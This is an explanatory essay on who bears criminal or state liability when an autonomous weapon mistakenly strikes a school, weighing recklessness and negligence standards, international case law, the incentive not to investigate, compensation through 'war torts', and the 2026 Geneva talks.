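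Jain's argument is hardest to complete in this case of emergent autonomy, where the weapon's behaviour depends on sensor data and probabilities. Perpetration through another requires intent or knowledge, and this commander had neither. Command responsibility has a lower standard, but the weapon is probably not a subordinate, and the commander had no warning to act on. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a system working at machine speed may give a commander no warning before the harm occurs. According to Danaher, applying either doctrine here means relying on recklessness or negligence, and even that might not close the gap.

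### How large a risk has to be

Some lawyers think recklessness requires the accused to have considered the risk substantial. Others think the accused need only have known of the risk, and the court decides whether it was substantial. Danaher observes that the choice matters in war because a risk that would alarm a civilian may be routine for a commander. The second view seems better, since the first would give the best defence to the officers who care least about civilians.

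They also disagree about whether the commander must have recognised a danger to a particular group of people or only a general danger of civilian casualties. The commander in the school case would be acquitted under the first test, because nobody had thought about scaffolding, while almost every commander in every war would meet the second. To be responsible, someone who throws bricks off a motorway bridge must realise that there is traffic below, but need not know whose car is there. By the same reasoning, it should be enough for the commander to have known that the weapon might attack an occupied civilian building in this town, without knowing which one or why.

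The risk of a wrongful attack depends on how many engagements one counts. Suppose, for illustration, that the weapon wrongly attacks civilians in 0.5% of its engagements and that its errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrongful attack in *n* engagements is then 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is 0.5% for one engagement, about 22% for 50, and over 99% for 1,000.

A lieutenant who launches the weapon at one target takes a 0.5% risk of a wrongful strike, which many people would call small. The commander who sends it into the town for 50 engagements takes a risk of more than one in five, and a general who approves it for a campaign of 1,000 engagements should expect about five wrongful strikes. All three know the same error rate, and their risks are equal if a court considers only the strike on the school. But the general, despite being furthest from the school, took by far the largest risk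 if the court considers everything each of them authorised.

Adding up risks cannot alone establish guilt, because a general who sends infantry into a long war can also be practically sure that some soldiers will shoot civilians by mistake. Recklessness requires an unjustified risk, and whether a risk is justified depends partly on the alternatives. If soldiers clearing the town would have wrongly attacked civilians in 2% of their engagements, using the weapon may have been the more careful choice.

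The assumption of independent errors is also unrealistic, since copies of the same software tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose every error involves a building with scaffolding on its roof, and such buildings make up one in 200 of the weapon's targets. The average error rate is still 0.5%, but the risk is zero for most buildings and close to certainty for those with scaffolding, such as the school. A commander who knows only the average is unaware of this, but one who knows the pattern and sends the weapon down a street full of scaffolding is close to knowing that it will attack civilians.

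### What the courts accept

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision sets a different standard. For a consequence such as civilian deaths, the accused must have meant to cause it or been aware that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. Coco reports that ICC judges have generally required a high degree of certainty. A commander who knew of a 0.5% error rate would fall far short of that standard.

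The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied its lower standard of recklessness to Stanislav Galić, a general whose forces besieged Sarajevo, at trial in 2003 and on appeal in 2006. It followed the International Committee of the Red Cross's commentary on the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which describes a reckless person as one who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening".

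Taken literally, those words cover the commander in the third version, who knew the weapon sometimes errs and used it anyway. But in 2004 the same tribunal's appeal judges held in the Blaškić case that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice", a passage that *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* quotes. A risk of 0.5% could easily be too low, though the passage doesn't set a minimum.

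The two standards could lead to different verdicts on one of Crootof's examples, a person who recklessly uses an AWS in a city when the weapon cannot distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. A court that followed Galić could convict that person. The ICC might well acquit, unless the prosecutor could show that unlawful strikes were virtually certain.

### What a reasonable commander would foresee

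If the commander was not reckless, a prosecutor might turn to negligence. A new weapon has little or no record in combat, so it is hard to say what a reasonable commander would have expected from it. Danaher notes that a reasonable commander always foresees some risk from a lethal weapon. If that were enough for liability, commanders might stop using such weapons and companies might stop developing them. Opponents of AWS would welcome this, but it would trouble people who expect the weapons to have benefits, as self-driving cars may.

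The strength of the deterrent depends on what a commander has to do to avoid blame. If every strike on civilians counted as proof of negligence, armies might give up even weapons that make fewer mistakes than soldiers. A court could instead ask whether the commander read the test results, used the weapon only in the kinds of surroundings where it had been tested, and arranged for someone to monitor it. A careful commander would have little to fear from this standard, and the commander in the third version might well meet it.

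Under current international law, negligence is generally not enough for a war crime, except that military commanders can be held responsible for subordinates' crimes they "should have known" about. Coco notes that people who failed to test a weapon properly may therefore escape international prosecution, and suggests that a negligence standard could fill the gap. Vuletić (2025), in *Accountability in Autonomous Combat*, proposes a new offence of negligent deployment of autonomous weapon systems. It would apply to people responsible for designing, deploying or controlling the weapon if their negligence caused unlawful harm or a substantial risk of it.

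Crootof opposes criminal liability for negligence in war. She argues that lethal accidents are inevitable where killing is lawful, so commanders would all become war criminals and the label would lose its force. She also argues that prosecutors would bring few cases, and that those few would look political. Finally, she doubts that an offence limited to autonomous weapons systems would stay limited, since it is hard to justify punishing a careless officer for using one weapon but not another that does the same damage.

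The first argument is overstated, because negligence means falling below the standard of a reasonable commander, and many accidents happen to people who meet it. The second is harder to answer, though extending the offence to all weapons might not be a bad thing. Crootof herself gives examples of such liability. In 1921 a German court convicted a captain of causing death through culpable negligence after he passed on what he wrongly believed was an order to kill wounded enemies. American military law makes some negligent killings a crime, and Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for war crimes committed negligently. A separate, lesser offence like Vuletić's would also distinguish a careless officer from one who meant to kill children, much as the law distinguishes manslaughter from murder.

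### The incentive not to investigate

Jonathan Kwik argues in *I Plead Ignorance* (2026) that a rule that punishes only people who knew of a risk may encourage them not to find out about it. Modern AI behaves in unpredictable and unintuitive ways, so users of AWS can easily remain ignorant of the danger to civilians. Kwik argues that they can stay ignorant even after the weapon has killed civilians once. He sets out a series of targeting scenarios, then models how a user's state of mind changes on hearing of an earlier incident, depending on whether the user looks into it.

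In the school case, a commander who orders an inquiry learns about the scaffolding. If the commander then sends the weapon to a similar street and it hits a clinic, a prosecutor has strong evidence of recklessness and perhaps of knowledge. A commander who orders no inquiry still knows only that the weapon sometimes errs, which was not enough to convict anyone the first time. The laws of war require commanders to take constant care to spare civilians, and Kwik concludes that the present rules on criminal liability reward them for neglecting the monitoring and post-battle analysis that such care involves.

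This weakens Spadaro's assurance that operators and commanders are on notice after a first malfunction. They know that something went wrong, but they may not know much about when it will happen again. Crootof quotes similar doubts from Human Rights Watch, which asked whether an unlawful act by one robot would put commanders on notice about every robot of the same model, or about other kinds of unlawful act. For identical software in similar conditions, the answer to the first question should usually be yes, because copies of a program, unlike different soldiers, are likely to make the same mistakes, such as confusing scaffolding with antennas.

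The incentive is weaker than it looks if other penalties apply. The Red Cross commentary treats a failure to seek precise information as culpable negligence that deserves at least disciplinary punishment. Many national courts also treat people who deliberately avoid the truth as if they knew it, though this helps only if the prosecutor can show that the commander suspected what an inquiry would find. A negligence offence would weaken the incentive further, because a commander could be guilty of it for failing to investigate. Crootof's case against such an offence does not address this incentive.

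### Making the state pay

If everyone took reasonable care, nobody could be convicted for the strike on the school, even under a negligence offence. Crootof thinks nobody should be convicted in that case, but that the families should have a claim against the state. She proposes the term "war torts" for serious violations of the laws of war that make a state responsible, whether or not anyone is guilty of a crime. (A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can seek compensation.) The same incident could be both a war tort and a war crime.

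She favours strict liability for AWS, so the state would have to pay even if it had been careful. Victims could rarely prove that a particular programmer or officer was careless, or that the carelessness caused the harm. Domestic law already imposes strict liability on people who keep dangerous animals or engage in abnormally dangerous activities. States also choose which weapons to buy and have the money to compensate victims, so making them pay might discourage them from overusing AWS.

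Crootof's main example is Iran Air Flight 655, which the American warship *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had mislabelled the airliner as an F-14 fighter, and the crew authorised the system to fire despite data suggesting that the aircraft was no threat. The United States offered compensation soon afterwards and agreed in 1996, after Iran sued, to pay the families $61.8 million, but it never admitted fault. Crootof infers that states may object less to paying than to accepting moral blame. That is plausible, but a state that sometimes pays on its own terms may still refuse a binding duty to pay every time.

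She argues that holding states responsible would require only clarifying existing law, under which a state must make full reparation for its violations. SIPRI's analysis suggests that more would be needed. The general rules on state responsibility do not require fault, but the rule the state is accused of breaking might. The Additional Protocol prohibits making civilians "the object of attack", which some lawyers think covers only deliberate attacks. On that reading, the mistaken strike on the school may not break this rule, so the state might owe no reparation under it. But some experts think other rules, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks, are not limited to deliberate conduct. To guarantee the families compensation, states would probably have to agree to a new rule.

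Jain's web of responsibility also includes civil liability, but the list of possible defendants she takes from Heyns does not include the state. Suing the people and companies on that list would be difficult. Coco says that manufacturers of AWS do not typically owe a duty of care to the people their weapons might harm. The families would also have to find out whose mistake caused the strike, which Crootof's proposal would not require. Her proposal would not satisfy Sparrow, who wanted a person to answer for the deaths, but it would compensate families when convicting anyone would be unjust.

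### Heller and Bo on mistakes in war

Human soldiers can also kill civilians without anyone being guilty. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller gives the examples of a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions and a soldier who attacks a vehicle, genuinely believing it is an enemy tank. He argues that accountability gaps created by AWS matter only if they are larger than those that exist when states use human soldiers. He expects AWS to misidentify fewer targets than human soldiers do.

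Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that an accountability gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. She argues that people often use the word "mistake" to cover up targeting failures. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's account of how an analyst can blame the commander for an unrealistic casualty estimate while the commander blames the intelligence, so that everyone involved can feel innocent. AI adds more people to this process, including those who label the training data.

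She also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison. Armies lack statistics on human targeting errors, and an accuracy rate from one set of tests may not hold in a different place. People and machines choose targets together, so it is often unclear which made an error. According to one source in a press report that Bo cites, Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds on each target that the Lavender system had marked, checking only that the target was male.

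Heller is right that it would be odd to demand a culprit for every machine error while excusing the same error by a soldier. But even if AWS are more accurate, they could leave more deaths unpunished, because armies may use them more often. In the invented example, soldiers who err in 2% of 1,000 engagements make about 20 wrongful attacks. If the weapon is cheap and quick enough that the army uses it in 5,000 engagements, an error rate of 0.5% produces about 25 wrongful attacks.

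Bo expects the law to put more weight on failures to supervise and on which risks people could foresee. This would help when a careless decision led to an apparent accident, but not in the third version if everyone did their job properly. She also warns that courts may blame the wrong person. People kept holding pilots responsible for accidents even as automated systems took over more of the flying. A court might likewise blame the commander for the attack on the school simply because the commander was closest to the weapon.

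### Prosecutions and the Geneva talks

No court had needed to choose between these views as of 2025, when Bo wrote that nobody had been prosecuted for war crimes committed with AWS or other AI-enabled targeting systems.

Governments may change the rules before a case comes up. At United Nations talks in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents, according to Reuters (2026) in *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*. The compromise means the rules could be binding or optional, according to NPR (2026) in *Killer robots: U.N. talks fall short of hopes for legally binding rules*.

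The agreement starts a drafting process and does not decide who would be criminally liable for a strike like the one on the school. Coco cites the UN expert group's existing principle that humans remain responsible, which appears in the group's 2019 report and a draft text of December 2025. That principle does not settle which human is liable or what that person must have known.

New rules could still affect the school case even if they didn't mention criminal law. If they required commanders to test a weapon in conditions like those where they plan to use it, or to investigate every strike on civilians, a court would have a clearer standard for judging whether a commander acted reasonably. A binding duty to investigate would also reduce the advantage of staying ignorant, because a state would be in breach if its commanders failed to investigate, regardless of what they knew about the weapon.
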